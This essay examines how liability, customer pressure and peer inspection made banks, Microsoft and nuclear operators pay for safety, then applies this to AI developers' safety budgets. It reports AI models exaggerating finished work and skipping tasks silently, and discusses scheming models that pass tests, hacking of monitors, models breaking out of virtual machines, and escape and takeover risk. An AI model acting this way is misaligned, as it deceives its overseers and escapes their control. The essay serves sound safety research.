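An AI developer's claim that a safeguard would be ruinously expensive therefore deserves some scepticism, especially if it has not yet tried to build one. Anthropic's filters became far cheaper once its engineers had a reason to improve them, much as PVC production did. But low spending is a bad sign if the developer has accepted less protection without saying so, as the lead smelters did.

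Large construction projects usually cost more than forecast. Harrington and colleagues were puzzled that regulations so often cost less than expected, given the notorious overruns of defence programmes and other first-of-a-kind projects. One explanation is that contractors and officials who want a project to go ahead have reason to understate its cost, while companies facing a regulation have reason to exaggerate. Honest planners can also underestimate a project's total cost by choosing the components whose costs they have most underestimated. A data centre built to keep out the most capable state attackers would be both a safety measure and a first-of-a-kind construction project. It could easily cost more than forecast, even if the developer that objected to it had exaggerated the cost of other safety measures.

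## Banks, software and nuclear power: what made companies pay

Some companies have spent heavily on protection even though no law required specific measures. American banks took more care over their cash machines because they had to refund disputed withdrawals. Microsoft paused work on Windows because it feared losing customers. Nuclear power companies let each other's staff inspect their plants because an accident at one could ruin them all.

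### Who pays for a disputed withdrawal

Suppose a customer says she never made a $200 cash withdrawal, but the bank's records show that someone used her card and the correct PIN. In one such American case, a court gave more weight to the customer's word than to the bank's experts. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, then required banks to refund disputed withdrawals unless they could prove that the customer was cheating. British banks usually told such customers that they were lying or mistaken, or that a friend or relative must have taken the money.

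According to Ross Anderson's *Why Cryptosystems Fail*, the American rule encouraged banks to develop better encryption and to use video, which could help settle disputes. The rule also let some customers make false claims, but these cost the average US bank only about $15,000 a year.

British banks turned complaints away, so they learned very little from them. Anderson estimated that a bank with 50,000 employees could expect staff to commit about two thefts of cards and PINs every working day if it issued them through its branches. The thieves mostly withdrew the money near the victim's home. The banks expected a computer fault to cause disputed withdrawals all over the country, so they took the local pattern as a sign that customers had been careless. A central record of complaints might have corrected this mistake, but the banks kept none, and dishonest employees knew they would probably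 get away with theft.

In June 1992 a British minister said that errors affected at most two of the three million cash-machine transactions made each day. Hundreds of customers were suing the banks, and as the case went on the official error rate rose to one in 250,000, then one in 100,000, then one in 34,000. Anderson guessed it was one in 10,000. At that rate, someone who used a cash machine every week for 50 years would have about a one in four chance of a problem.

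Anderson and Moore report in *The Economics of Information Security* that British banks, despite refusing to refund customers, spent more on security than American banks and still suffered more fraud. They attribute this to *moral hazard*, the tendency to be careless when someone else bears the loss. The American refund rule therefore seems to have made banks spend their security budgets more carefully, and a large budget is weak evidence that a company is well protected.

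This comparison covers only two countries, which differed in other ways, and Anderson was advising the customers who sued. Liability also didn't make American banks buy all the security they should have. At least 1,000 of them processed their own card transactions, and the card networks expected them to use a *security module*, a computer in a safe that hides PINs and encryption keys from the bank's programmers. By late 1990 only 300 had installed one, and some of the others thought it too expensive or too much trouble. But the account of how British banks threw away the evidence of their failures is detailed and convincing, and it doesn't depend on the exact fraud totals.

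### Making shops pay for missing chips

American card networks later used liability deliberately, to replace the magnetic stripe. A stripe's data never changes, so a thief can copy it onto a fake card. A chip produces a new code for each payment, but only if the shop's terminal can read it. Banks had to pay for the cards and shops for the terminals, and neither was of much use without the other, as with automatic couplers on railways. Banks bore most of the losses from fraud in shops, so the shops had little reason to buy terminals.

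In 2011 and 2012 the card networks announced that, from October 2015, a shop without a chip terminal would pay if a criminal used a counterfeit of a chip card there. If both the shop and the bank had the technology, or neither did, the bank would still pay.

The effect on shops was large. Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas (2018), in *The Initial Effects of EMV Migration on Chargebacks in the United States*, found that shops' fraud losses on in-person payments without a PIN rose sixfold. Shops lost about $9 for every $10,000 that customers paid by magnetic stripe and about two cents for every $10,000 paid by chip. A shop with $10 million a year in card sales would lose about $9,000 with its old terminals and about $20 with new ones. Its owner could compare that difference with the price of new terminals without knowing anything about encryption.

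Shops bought the terminals. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, the share of in-person credit and ordinary debit card spending that used both a chip card and a chip terminal rose from less than 5% in 2015 to nearly 90% in 2022. The change was unfair to some smaller shops, which had bought terminals in time but had to pay for fraud while they waited for someone to certify them. Petrol stations got until 2020 because, according to American Banker's *EMV's proving its mettle in counterfeit reduction*, converting them was slower and more expensive.

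Some card fraud moved from in-person to remote purchases. *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (Gerdes, Greene and Liu, 2018) found that in-person card fraud fell from $3.68 billion to $2.91 billion in the first year. Remote fraud, most of it online, rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion, because a chip doesn't stop a thief from typing a stolen card number into a website. Total card fraud rose by about $400 million, but spending also grew, so fraud as a share of all card spending hardly changed.

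The later results were disappointing even in shops. The figures below, from the Kansas City Fed's 2025 briefing and 2026 update, show fraud per $10,000 of in-person spending on ordinary debit cards.

| Network and type of fraud | 2015 | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa, Mastercard and similar: counterfeit cards | $9.00 | $9.10 | $8.00 |
| Visa, Mastercard and similar: lost or stolen cards | $1.60 | $4.50 | $4.80 |
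| Networks that traditionally use a PIN: counterfeit cards | $3.20 | $1.70 | $2.20 |
| Networks that traditionally use a PIN: lost or stolen cards | $1.10 | about $1.60 | $2.20 |

In Australia and France, counterfeit fraud was only about ten cents per $10,000 in 2021. American cards still had a magnetic stripe, and criminals learned to make copies with a damaged chip so that the terminal would read the stripe instead. Visa, Mastercard and similar networks also did not generally require a PIN, and in 2018 they stopped requiring a signature. Visa had shifted liability only for counterfeit cards, so its rule gave shops no reason to ask for a PIN, which would have stopped a thief with a stolen card.

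Banks' losses from debit card fraud barely changed between 2011 and 2023, while fraud grew. Independent Banker's *Fed report* (2025) puts total debit card fraud at $7.80 per $10,000 of spending in 2011 and $17.63 in 2023. Over the same period, the banks' share of the losses fell from 59.8% to 28.3%, according to Mass Market Retailers' *Fed report Visa Mastercard shift more debit fraud to merchants*. Multiplying the two gives a loss to the banks of about $4.70 per $10,000 in 2011 and $5.00 in 2023. Shops paid about half of the 2023 losses, which leaves more than a fifth for cardholders, up from about 2%. The banks could do a lot about fraud, but they had little more reason to do so in 2023 than in 2011.

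A liability rule for AI could go wrong in the same way. If developers had to pay for harm done with stolen model weights but not for harm done by their paying customers, they would probably secure the weights and leave the filters mostly unchanged.

### Microsoft stops work on Windows

Microsoft did not have to compensate customers for most of the damage caused by flaws in its software. In 2001 Code Red and Nimda, two *worms* (programs that copy themselves from one computer to another), spread through its products. Michael Howard, a security engineer at the company, recalls in Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022) that the worms led some customers to reconsider using its web server. That October, the team behind .NET, Microsoft's new platform for internet software, found worrying security bugs, so the company paused the team's work, trained everyone in security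 and looked for more bugs.

On January 15, 2002, Bill Gates sent a memo telling all Microsoft employees to put security ahead of new features. He gave a commercial reason, writing that otherwise people "simply won't be willing -- or able" to use the company's other work (Redmondmag, *Gates Urges Trustworthy Computing in Memo*, 2002).

Observers had reason to doubt Microsoft's commitment to Trustworthy Computing. Cherry (2002), in *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing*, counted it as the company's third security initiative in a year, but gave it a better chance than the others because it came from the top of the company. The Register mocked Gates for taking credit for a change that stopped Outlook, Microsoft's email program, from launching malicious attachments. It said that years of public humiliation had been needed to bring about the change.

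But Microsoft then stopped writing new code for the next server version of Windows in February. Cherry's *Security Coding Halt, New Hires* described the halt at the time as lasting one month. According to InternetNews' *Microsoft Spent $100M on Trustworthy Computing*, it lasted two, while more than 8,500 engineers searched millions of lines of Windows code for weaknesses. By July the company had spent over $100 million, and Fisher (2002), in *Microsoft Shelled Out Millions on Security*, reports that most of this was the cost of the halt. Even if the halt accounted for all of it, the cost was about $12,000 per engineer.

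Fear of losing customers is the best explanation for the timing. The worms were public and embarrassing, and customers could see which software had let the worms in and could buy another company's web server. Anderson and Moore offer a more cynical account, in which a company neglects security while it is trying to make its platform dominant, because security makes it harder for other firms to write programs for the platform. Once the platform is dominant, the company can add security, and may add too much in order to lock customers in. Windows was already dominant by 2002, which probably helps to explain why Microsoft could stop for two months, but not why it did so a few months after the worms.

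It is harder to establish whether the money bought better security, because there is no good count of flaws before and after. Microsoft has published more than 7,600 vulnerabilities in 20 years, but that number depends on how many products the company sells and how hard people look for flaws. Since 2011, Microsoft has paid outside researchers more than $40 million to look. James Forshaw, one of those researchers, thinks exploitable bugs are definitely harder to find than in 2002, but there are more places to look for them. Ten years after the memo, experts inside and outside the company said in Silicon UK's *Microsoft's Trustworthy Computing* that Windows had become harder to break into.

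The lasting gains probably came more from changes to routine work than from the two-month search. Microsoft made security checks part of how it developed every product, and in 2003 it began releasing fixes on a regular schedule. It also built defences into its compilers, the tools that turn a programmer's code into a working program. Ordinary programmers could block whole classes of attack by changing a few settings, with almost no extra work.

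### Nuclear plants inspect each other

In 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. The public reaction kept the American nuclear industry from expanding for more than three decades, which hurt even companies that had nothing to do with the accident. Joseph Rees named his book *Hostages of Each Other* after this predicament. Drawing on more than 100 interviews, Rees describes safety practices before the accident as appalling and gives much of the credit for their improvement to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the power companies founded in December 1979.

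INPO has no legal power over its members. *Changing Business as Usual* (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, 2011), which considered whether the oil industry should copy INPO, gives the best short account of how it works. Every two years, INPO sent a team of about 20 people to each of the country's 66 nuclear sites for two weeks. A third were permanent INPO staff, a third were on loan from power companies for up to two years, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that one visit. They watched operators handle simulated emergencies and looked at maintenance, training and how the plant dealt with its own mistakes. The inspectors from power companies ran reactors for a living, so they were hard to fool, and they took what they learned back to their own plants.

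The team's work led to a grade from 1 (the best) to 5. Once a year INPO's president gathered the chief executives of all 26 companies in a private room and read out every site's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 meant the plant had to shut down, but no plant had received one since the late 1980s. About 40% of plants got a 1, and INPO praised them in front of everyone at dinner, which a former executive compared to winning an Academy Award.

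The power companies jointly owned an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which could see the grades and charged less for plants with good ones. It covered damage to the companies' own plants, the cost of decontamination and interruptions to the power supply. No company ever left INPO. One that did would have had to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight from somewhere else, and would probably have lost its cover. The insurance did not cover the full harm that a meltdown could do to the neighbours, and a federal law limited what the companies would have to pay for that harm. But most of the precautions that protect a reactor also protect the people who live near it.

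INPO also had the backing of a federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at Peach Bottom, another plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees were asleep on the job. INPO sent letters, held meetings and inspected again, but the owner, Philadelphia Electric, still did not satisfy it. The Commission then ordered the plant to close. When the company proposed a plan for reopening, a panel of executives from the rest of the industry condemned it, and several of the company's leaders lost their jobs in 1988. Peer pressure alone had failed for years, but it worked once the owner could not reopen the plant without satisfying its critics.

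The companies accepted all this from each other because each feared that another's negligence could put it out of business. Lending a good engineer to a badly run plant was therefore worth the engineer's time. The price was also modest, since INPO's 2010 budget of $99 million came to less than $1 million for each of the country's 104 reactors.

*Changing Business as Usual* reports far fewer emergency shutdowns at nuclear plants and a sixfold improvement on radiation since the 1980s. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, cites 1998 research that found INPO's work also kept plants running at full power more of the time. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million, so avoiding ten in a year would roughly pay for the whole organisation. INPO's exact share of the improvement is unknown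 because the regulator, the insurer and the owners all wanted the same things, though the regulator's current head calls INPO's inspections much more intrusive than the government's.

Self-policing has gone badly where these supports were missing. The American Petroleum Institute wrote safety standards for offshore drilling while lobbying for the oil companies. People in the industry told the Deepwater Horizon commission that the institute's standards had fallen to a level that almost every company could already meet. In 2004 the US financial regulator let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary scheme. It abandoned the scheme as a failure in 2008, after Bear Stearns collapsed.

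INPO is struggling to recruit new reactor companies. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a government programme to build new kinds of reactor had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers. Some of the others said they might join later, and one adviser said it was too early to commit before the regulator had set its own rules. An accident at any of these companies could still ruin the rest of the industry. But most have never run a reactor, so they have not seen the savings from fewer shutdowns and tend to regard INPO as another expense.

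### Would the same pressures work on AI developers?

Five conditions helped make these companies pay: losses were visible, performance could be measured, there were few companies, harm could be insured, and there was time to learn. AI developers are also fairly few, but the other four conditions hold only partly or not at all for them.

AI developers have now had some visible losses, mainly from models that misbehave. The break-in at Hugging Face affected OpenAI roughly as Code Red affected Microsoft, and OpenAI stopped some of its work within weeks. The theft of model weights is more like the British cash machines, because a company that discovers a theft has reasons to keep quiet. No AI accident has hurt every developer as Three Mile Island hurt every nuclear company. After a smaller accident, customers can move to a rival, so the rival has little reason to help prevent the next one.

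*Measurable performance* is hard to achieve for the worst dangers. Card companies can count their fraud losses, and INPO can count emergency shutdowns. An AI developer can likewise measure how often its filters let a dangerous question through. But it cannot count the state hackers it failed to notice, and a misaligned model may behave well in a test because it recognises the test. Measuring the wrong thing can be worse than measuring nothing. The oil company BP reported that injuries and spills had fallen by about 75% since 1999, and it rewarded managers for preventing personal injuries, but it gave much less attention to the risk of explosions. An explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005, and the Deepwater Horizon blowout killed 11 in 2010. An AI developer that judged its safety by refusal rates could similarly neglect more serious dangers.

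Fewer firms are at the frontier of AI than the 26 that could fit in INPO's private room. That should make it easier for them to agree on inspections and to notice who is not taking part. However, World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* mentions that oil executives worried about revealing proprietary techniques to inspectors from other companies, and AI developers have even more reason to worry. Most power companies in 1979 had a local monopoly, so they lost nothing by showing each other how they ran a reactor. An Anthropic engineer who spent two weeks inspecting OpenAI might learn ideas worth billions of dollars. Inspectors who work for neither company would avoid this problem, though they would know less about how a frontier developer operates. An American club would also have no power over Chinese developers, whose accidents could harm its members too.

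AI's smaller accidents are insurable, but its largest are not. Insurers prefer risks that strike one customer at a time, as house fires usually do. Anderson and Moore point out that a single software flaw can strike thousands of companies at once, and they doubt that Microsoft could have bought insurance if it had been legally liable for its flaws. A flaw in a popular AI model could also affect many customers at once, and the damage could exceed what any insurer can pay. The nuclear case suggests a partial solution. An insurer that covered only a developer's own losses, such as stolen trade secrets or weeks without service, could require inspections and charge more for bad results. The premiums would be too low to reflect the danger to everyone else, but the inspections would help protect them too.

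*Time to learn* is the condition that AI developers are furthest from meeting. The card networks gave shops more than three years' notice, and chips then took another seven years to reach nearly 90% of in-person spending. Almost nine years passed between INPO's founding and the dismissals at Philadelphia Electric that made other companies take it seriously. The reactors hardly changed in that time, so a lesson from 1980 was still useful in 1988. Frontier developers replace their models every few months, so what they learn goes out of date much sooner. They could save years by copying INPO's methods, but inspectors would still need to win a dispute with a powerful developer before the others could be sure that a bad grade mattered.

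## The argument that safety can be cheap and useful

Liability rules, shared insurers and inspection clubs take years to build, and developers may train dangerous models before these are in place. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned, has therefore put much of its effort into planning for a developer that will accept only a small safety tax. Its researchers look for the protection possible within that limit, and they count annoyance to engineers as part of the tax.

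Few people would object to cheap protection, but people disagree about how much of it exists and whether asking for it makes further protection harder to get.

### Two ways to get more safety

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, explains the reasoning in the organization's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* (2026). In this model, a developer makes an AI system safer by giving up some of its usefulness, but only up to a limit. Someone who wants more safety can invent techniques that provide more protection for each unit of lost usefulness, or persuade the developer to give up more, which raises its safety budget. A slightly bigger budget might allow for another monitor, while a much bigger one might mean not training a model at all.

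A developer with a budget of 3 units might have three safety measures to choose from. Measure A costs 1 unit and cuts the risk of a disaster by 30%, B costs 2 and cuts it by 40%, and C costs 10 and cuts it by 80%. The developer can afford A and B. If the cuts are independent, A leaves 70% of the risk and B leaves 60% of that, so 42% of the original risk remains.

C is the most effective measure, so a researcher might spend a year halving its cost from 10 to 5. The developer has only 3 units to spend, so it still couldn't afford C and the remaining risk would be the same. The table shows how much of the original risk remains when the developer buys the best combination it can afford.

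| Safety budget | Risk left if C costs 10 | Risk left if C costs 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 42% | 42% |
| 5 | 42% | 20% |
| 8 | 42% | 8.4% |
| 10 | 20% | 8.4% |
| 13 | 8.4% | 8.4% |

Raising the budget from 3 to 5 would also achieve nothing if C still cost 10. Together, a researcher who makes C cheaper and a campaigner who raises the budget would cut the remaining risk from 42% to 20%. If the budget stays at 3, the researcher should work on cheap measures instead. Halving the cost of B would free one unit, which could pay for a new measure that cut the remaining risk by 20%, from 42% to about 34%.

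These calculations overestimate the reduction in risk if the measures overlap. If A catches only failures that B also catches, buying both leaves 60% of the risk, the same as buying B alone.

### The rushed reasonable developer

Shlegeris first used the model to think about what he calls the *rushed reasonable developer*, which agrees with safety researchers about everything but is short of time. It might have a rival one year behind and believe that letting the rival catch up would be disastrous. It must weigh *action risk*, the chance that its own AI causes a catastrophe, against *inaction risk*, the chance that somebody else causes one because the developer moved too slowly.

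If another month of testing would lower the action risk by 1 percentage point but raise the inaction risk by 2, this developer should skip the test, even if it cares only about preventing a catastrophe. If it then finds evidence that its model is *scheming*, which means hiding misaligned aims to get past safety checks, the same month of testing might lower the action risk by 5 points, which would make the delay worthwhile. Researchers can therefore help by finding out which dangers are real and by making safety measures cheaper.

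Redwood sometimes measures usefulness as speed. If a safety precaution slowed all of a developer's work by 20%, ten months of progress would take twelve and a half months, using up two and a half months of a one-year lead.

An awkward implication for people who worry about AI is that anything that makes this developer more capable also raises its safety budget, because a company that is far ahead has less need to move a month faster. Every company would like to believe this about itself. Shlegeris thinks the effect on safety budgets is weaker than it looks, since advances reach rivals through products, new employees, hacking and conversations at parties.

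The exercise did make the research more practical. Staff at AI companies often complain that safety researchers make impractical suggestions. Shlegeris thinks working within a developer's constraints taught him and his colleague Ryan Greenblatt to make better tradeoffs.

Most real developers don't share a safety researcher's beliefs. They may think misalignment is less likely, or care more about commercial success. The model can still work if people who do share those beliefs have something to bargain with. If several valuable engineers threatened to quit, for example, the company might give up 3 units to keep them, and the engineers would spend those units on A and B even if the company didn't believe in the danger. The model works much less well when the pressure comes from people with other priorities, because the company will then choose whatever measures satisfy them.

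### Ten people and 3% of the computers

In January 2025, Shlegeris's *Ten people on the inside* described a much less promising developer. Its leaders occasionally talk about AI risk but don't take misalignment very seriously. Ten employees do, but they have little influence and can change things only as long as the company finds it easier to leave them alone than to fire them. Shlegeris thought this situation was "scarily plausible", since the leading developer might be careless, or several companies might build powerful AI at about the same time, and at least some of them would probably be careless.

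A developer at the other extreme insists on a full safety case. Shlegeris would expect it to aim for less than a 1% chance that its AIs escape in their first year of use, and less than 5% even if the AIs try hard to defeat the safeguards. He doubts that companies can meet that standard while competing with each other.

Greenblatt (2025) describes the steps between these extremes in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*. In Plan A, with strong international cooperation, the world might take ten years over the most dangerous stage of development. In Plan B, the US government alone might secure one to three years for safety work. In Plan C, a leading company might use its own lead of two to nine months. In Plan D, nobody secures any significant time, and a small team inside the company does what it can with limited computing power.

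The ten employees could collect evidence of danger, install safeguards, or do research towards a model that people could trust with more of the work. Their safeguards would have to use few resources, and Shlegeris imagined the team having perhaps 3% of the company's computing power. The safeguards also couldn't make anyone else's job harder, because the company would remove any that did. A complicated system would be acceptable if the team ran all of it. Shlegeris wanted outside researchers to design safeguards that the ten could adopt, since he expected far more people who worry about catastrophe to be outside such a company than inside it.

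Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that there are "approximately zero useful things" that can be done without making anyone's work harder. Even getting information about a system, he said, means bothering the people who run it. He made a partial exception for monitoring that reviews the company's internal use of AI after the fact, which would disrupt only a few people. Another critic added that much of a fast-moving company's equipment barely works, so colleagues will want something in return for the risk of breaking it.

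The critics also thought 3% was too high. Ten people would be about 1% of a company with 1,000 researchers. A defender of the 3% figure argued that the team could get more than that, because some of its projects, such as monitoring internal use, would look sensible to colleagues for other reasons. Shah also started from 1%, but lowered the estimate to about 0.3%, or perhaps 1% for a very well-chosen team. Shah's reasons were that this kind of team doesn't normally need a lot of computing power, and that the company would value its results less than other people's.

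The amount of compute a safety team gets matters less than it seems to, because some techniques need far less than others. OpenAI estimates that monitoring needs a fifth as much compute as the work it covers. At that rate, a team with 3% of the company's compute could monitor work that uses 15% of it, and a team with 0.3% could monitor work that uses only 1.5%. Anthropic's latest filters add only about 1% to the compute used, and with a safeguard that light, the team with 0.3% could cover work that uses 30%. The filters do a much narrower job than monitoring, but the comparison shows why Redwood wants techniques that need less compute. Shah, too, thought that a team could do useful work with 0.3%.

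The objection about other people's work is more serious, and the companies' actions in 2026 largely support it. Anthropic's new access limits and OpenAI's decision to halt research jobs made many people's work harder, and ten employees with no authority could not have imposed either. Anthropic's filters are the best counterexample, since most customers never notice them, but the company's leaders had wanted the filters and paid a large team to develop them.

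Shah also doubted that ten safety researchers picked at random would accomplish much. A supporter of the plan agreed that at least some of them would need unusual drive and political skill. They could also face obstacles that skill would not remove. The company might stop teams from sharing information, or decide that people who worry about misalignment cause trouble and stop hiring them. It might also give its most important project to a small trusted group, and the ten could then use their whole allowance watching the wrong models.

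Some people who could be among the ten would rather leave. Shlegeris usually advises against leaving a company that has very few safety staff. He made an exception for Anthropic, which has so many that one more makes less difference to what the company does. Benton announced a move to METR in the late summer of 2026, in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), after concluding that competition pushes every frontier developer to underinvest in safety. The move is consistent with Shlegeris's advice, but it also suggests that a company with many more than ten concerned employees can still spend too little on safety.

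### What the company gets back

Some safety measures recover part of their cost. Security protects trade secrets, monitoring finds faults, and a reliable model should be easier to sell to businesses. In the earlier example, if C saved the developer 8 units by preventing faults, its net cost would fall from 10 to 2. The developer could then buy A and C with its 3 units, leaving 14% of the risk. One reply to *Ten people on the inside* recommended looking for such measures, including ones that catch jailbreaks.

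The evidence is best for faults that customers notice. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Greenblatt describes months of trouble with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On long and difficult tasks, the models often exaggerated what they had done, played down problems, or stopped early and reported that they had finished. When Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 a small research project that involved reproducing a published experiment, it often skipped substantial parts without saying so. If asked directly whether it had followed all the instructions, it typically said it had not.

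Businesses won't keep paying for unfinished work, so developers have a strong reason to fix this. Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that the problem would be much smaller within a year on the kind of task he was setting, and a 45% chance that it would almost disappear. But he thought it would very likely persist on tasks where even experts often disagree about whether the work is good. Nobody can test a plan for controlling an AI that doesn't exist yet the way a customer can test a program by running it. A developer could therefore satisfy nearly all its customers with a model that does careless safety research and makes it look thorough.

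Some repairs might hide the problem. A developer that adjusts its training until the complaints stop may get an honest model, or one that cheats in training but behaves well in front of customers, as a scheming model would. Greenblatt also expects companies to train models on customers' real work, partly to remove these faults. He worries that this could teach a model to care about how its work looks over longer and longer periods, and eventually to tamper with the evidence people use to judge it.

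Greenblatt thinks commercial incentives help quite a lot but don't solve the problem. He advises safety researchers to leave ordinary programming faults to the companies, which will probably fix them anyway, and to work on the tasks that are hardest to check. He is also reluctant to help AI companies make more money, because he thinks their success speeds up AI development. For people who share that view, a safety measure that is good for business has a less obvious drawback.

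Monitoring for disasters also requires more coverage than monitoring for common faults. A company that reviews a random tenth of its model's sessions will quickly find a fault that occurs a thousand times a day, but it has a 90% chance of missing a single attempt to copy the model's weights. To catch that attempt reliably, it would have to review every session, at up to ten times the cost, and it would learn little more about the common fault.

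Private and public interests seem to overlap more for security, because theft of a developer's secrets harms the developer directly. Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher who recently joined OpenAI's board, appealed to both interests in a November 2026 interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*. Speaking as a private citizen, he urged developers to pause further improvements to their algorithms until they can secure their weights and research secrets. Otherwise, he argued, China could steal a very powerful AI while its abilities were growing fastest, and the developers would then be unable to slow down even if they could see their own models going wrong.

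An executive who has never worried about misalignment could accept half of Christiano's request, since no company wants a rival to get years of its research for free. But the executive would probably continue the research while building the defences, because losing a few secrets in the meantime might cost the company less than a pause. Only someone who wants to be able to slow down later has a good reason to accept the whole request.

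A company also has less interest in guarding a model as the model loses commercial value. If thieves steal a model that its developer replaced six months ago, the developer loses few sales. But the old model may be as useful for a cyberattack as it was at release, unless equally capable models are free to download by then. A developer that sets its security budget by what it could lose to competitors will protect its newest model well and may be careless with copies of older ones.

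There is less evidence that business customers will pay for safety beyond ordinary reliability. *AI 185 Preference Cascade*, a 2026 newsletter, gives one user's view of OpenAI's Astra. The writer would use Astra for ordinary work, including programming, but would take extra precautions, at some real cost, before using it for sufficiently high-stakes tasks. If customers in general felt this way and would pay 20% more for a model they trusted, but only on the riskiest 5% of their tasks, the developer's revenue would rise by only 1%.

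Even if safety helped sell AI products, some buyers would still prefer cheaper ones. The *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks* pair the idea of safety as a competitive advantage with the warning that "we're only as safe as the least safe model". Even if a careful developer won every bank and hospital as a customer, its competitors' models could remain just as unsafe.

### Do modest requests backfire?

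Shlegeris has become less keen on relying on a few employees and cheap techniques. In his 2026 account of the model, he wrote that he was now relatively more interested in pushing companies to accept bigger sacrifices. He worried that taking the companies' point of view had made him think too much about using weak influence well and too little about achieving major changes. He still thought it reasonably likely that a few people installing cheap measures would provide important protection.

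Larger requests also began to look less hopeless that year. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, report that in September chief executives of frontier developers called for a slowdown. A public call costs a company much less than a pause. Still, a researcher who asked those executives only for a slightly better monitor might have asked for less than they were prepared to give.

If a company hears that safety experts want a few cheap measures, it can adopt them and present the job as done. Some people who worry about AI therefore avoid discussing cheap measures in public. They may also hope that a very large demand will make a medium-sized one look reasonable.

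The strength of this objection depends on what the company does after refusing a request. Suppose C now costs 5 and the company would certainly agree to A and B, which would leave 42% of the risk. If a researcher asks for C instead and the company agrees, 20% of the risk will remain. If the company would do nothing after refusing C, asking for C is better on average only if the chance of agreement is above 72.5%. But if the company would still accept A and B after refusing C, the researcher loses nothing by asking for C first.

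Employees have good reason to fear a refusal because the company could fire them. An outside group with no access to lose has much less reason to fear one, so it makes sense for insiders to ask for what they can get and for outsiders to ask for what they think is necessary. The outsiders should avoid describing the insiders' requests as sufficient.

Critics also argue that cheap safeguards give false comfort, and that a company that feels safer will take more risks. Economists call this *risk compensation*, and a common example is a driver who goes faster because of a seat belt. If A and B cut the danger of each use of an AI to 42% of its original level, a developer would have to use it for about 2.4 times as much dangerous work to cancel out the benefit. That large a response is possible but a lot to assume. *Notes on risk compensation*, a forum discussion that applies the idea to AI, sensibly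 warns that a model with only this effect would be unrealistic in any field.

A related complaint is about *safety washing*, in which a company uses its safety work to make a dangerous project look responsible. A contributor to *How the AI safety community can counter safety washing* points out that people who worry about pandemics don't usually start virology companies to contain viruses better than their competitors do. This is a fair challenge to people who start AI companies for the sake of safety, but it has less force against ten employees of a company that would exist without them.

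The most serious form of the worry is that people will mistake a large improvement for an adequate one. Shlegeris expects AI companies to impose something like a 10% or 20% risk of an AI takeover each year. Starting from 20%, A and B would reduce the annual risk to 8.4%, and the chance of a takeover within five years would fall from 67% to 36%. Few other uses of 3 units would do as much good, but no regulator would knowingly accept the remaining risk. Stuart Russell, a professor of AI quoted in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, says companies need to make their systems "millions of times safer" to match the risks people accept from nuclear reactors. He doesn't expect them to do so without regulation. Even a millionfold reduction would take 39 independent measures as effective as A.

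Cheap safeguards may also stop working as AIs improve. A reader of Shlegeris's account of the model pointed out that many monitors are themselves open to attack, so AIs that are better at hacking could undo much of their benefit. OpenAI's strongest models broke out of hardened virtual machines in 2026, so this concern is not just theoretical. A developer that bought a cheap monitor in 2025 and never tested it against newer models could lose most of its protection without noticing.

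Researchers can reduce the false comfort by stating what their plans leave undone. The *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* presents its plan as a recommendation for using limited resources, and warns that developers will probably do something much less reasonable. A more optimistic 2025 essay on Anthropic's alignment blog proposes many largely independent safeguards, like the bumpers on a bowling lane, to catch a misaligned model early enough to correct it. The essay predicts that this could almost entirely remove the risk of unknowingly putting misaligned AIs in a position to do severe harm. That prediction covers AIs about as capable as human experts, so anyone who applies it to much stronger systems will feel safer than they should.

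Benton's proposal would help here too, because it would require companies to meet minimum standards and let independent assessors check that they do. A company that adopted A and B could still advertise its two safeguards, but it would also have to show whether they were enough to meet the standards.

Of the modest requests researchers can make, monitoring is the least likely to lower expectations, because it can produce evidence that justifies a larger request. Ten employees with a cheap monitor might catch a model trying to escape, and a company that would have spent 3 units on safety might then spend 10. But the company controls the team's findings. One reply to *Ten people on the inside* pointed out that a very irresponsible developer might stop the research or forbid the team to publish its results, and might not believe similar results from anyone else.

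## The argument from evidence of danger

Many people who worry about AI hope that a developer will accept a much larger safety tax once it catches its own model doing something dangerous. An executive can dismiss a researcher's warning as theory, but would find it harder to dismiss a log of the company's own model breaking into someone else's computers. In the earlier example of three safety measures, if such a log led the developer to raise its budget from 3 units to 10, the remaining risk would fall from 42% to 20%.

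In *Would catching your AIs trying to escape convince AI developers to slow down or undeploy?* (2024), Shlegeris gave reasons to doubt that it would. A single incident is ambiguous, so people who want to keep using the model can explain it away. Engineers can patch the weakness it exposed and declare the problem solved. Stopping is also expensive, because the company still has customers to serve and rivals to beat.

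He returned to the subject in *Buck Shlegeris on controlling AI that wants to take over* (2025), an interview with Rob Wiblin. He expected people who were very sceptical of misalignment to remain fairly sceptical after an escape attempt, and to get away with saying that "AIs do weird stuff sometimes". His own view would not change enormously either, because if he already thought there was a 30% chance that the model was misaligned, becoming certain would only roughly triple that probability.

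Suppose a misaligned model is 100 times as likely to attempt an escape as one that is merely erratic. After seeing an attempt, someone who had put the chance that the model is misaligned at 30% should raise it to about 98%, but a sceptic who had put it at 0.1% should raise it to only about 9%. If the sceptic also thinks erratic models attempt escapes fairly often, so that a misaligned model is only five times as likely to do so, one attempt raises the estimate from 0.1% to 0.5%. Four attempts would raise it to about 38% if they were independent, but a sceptic who blames the first on a badly designed test can blame the other three on the same thing.

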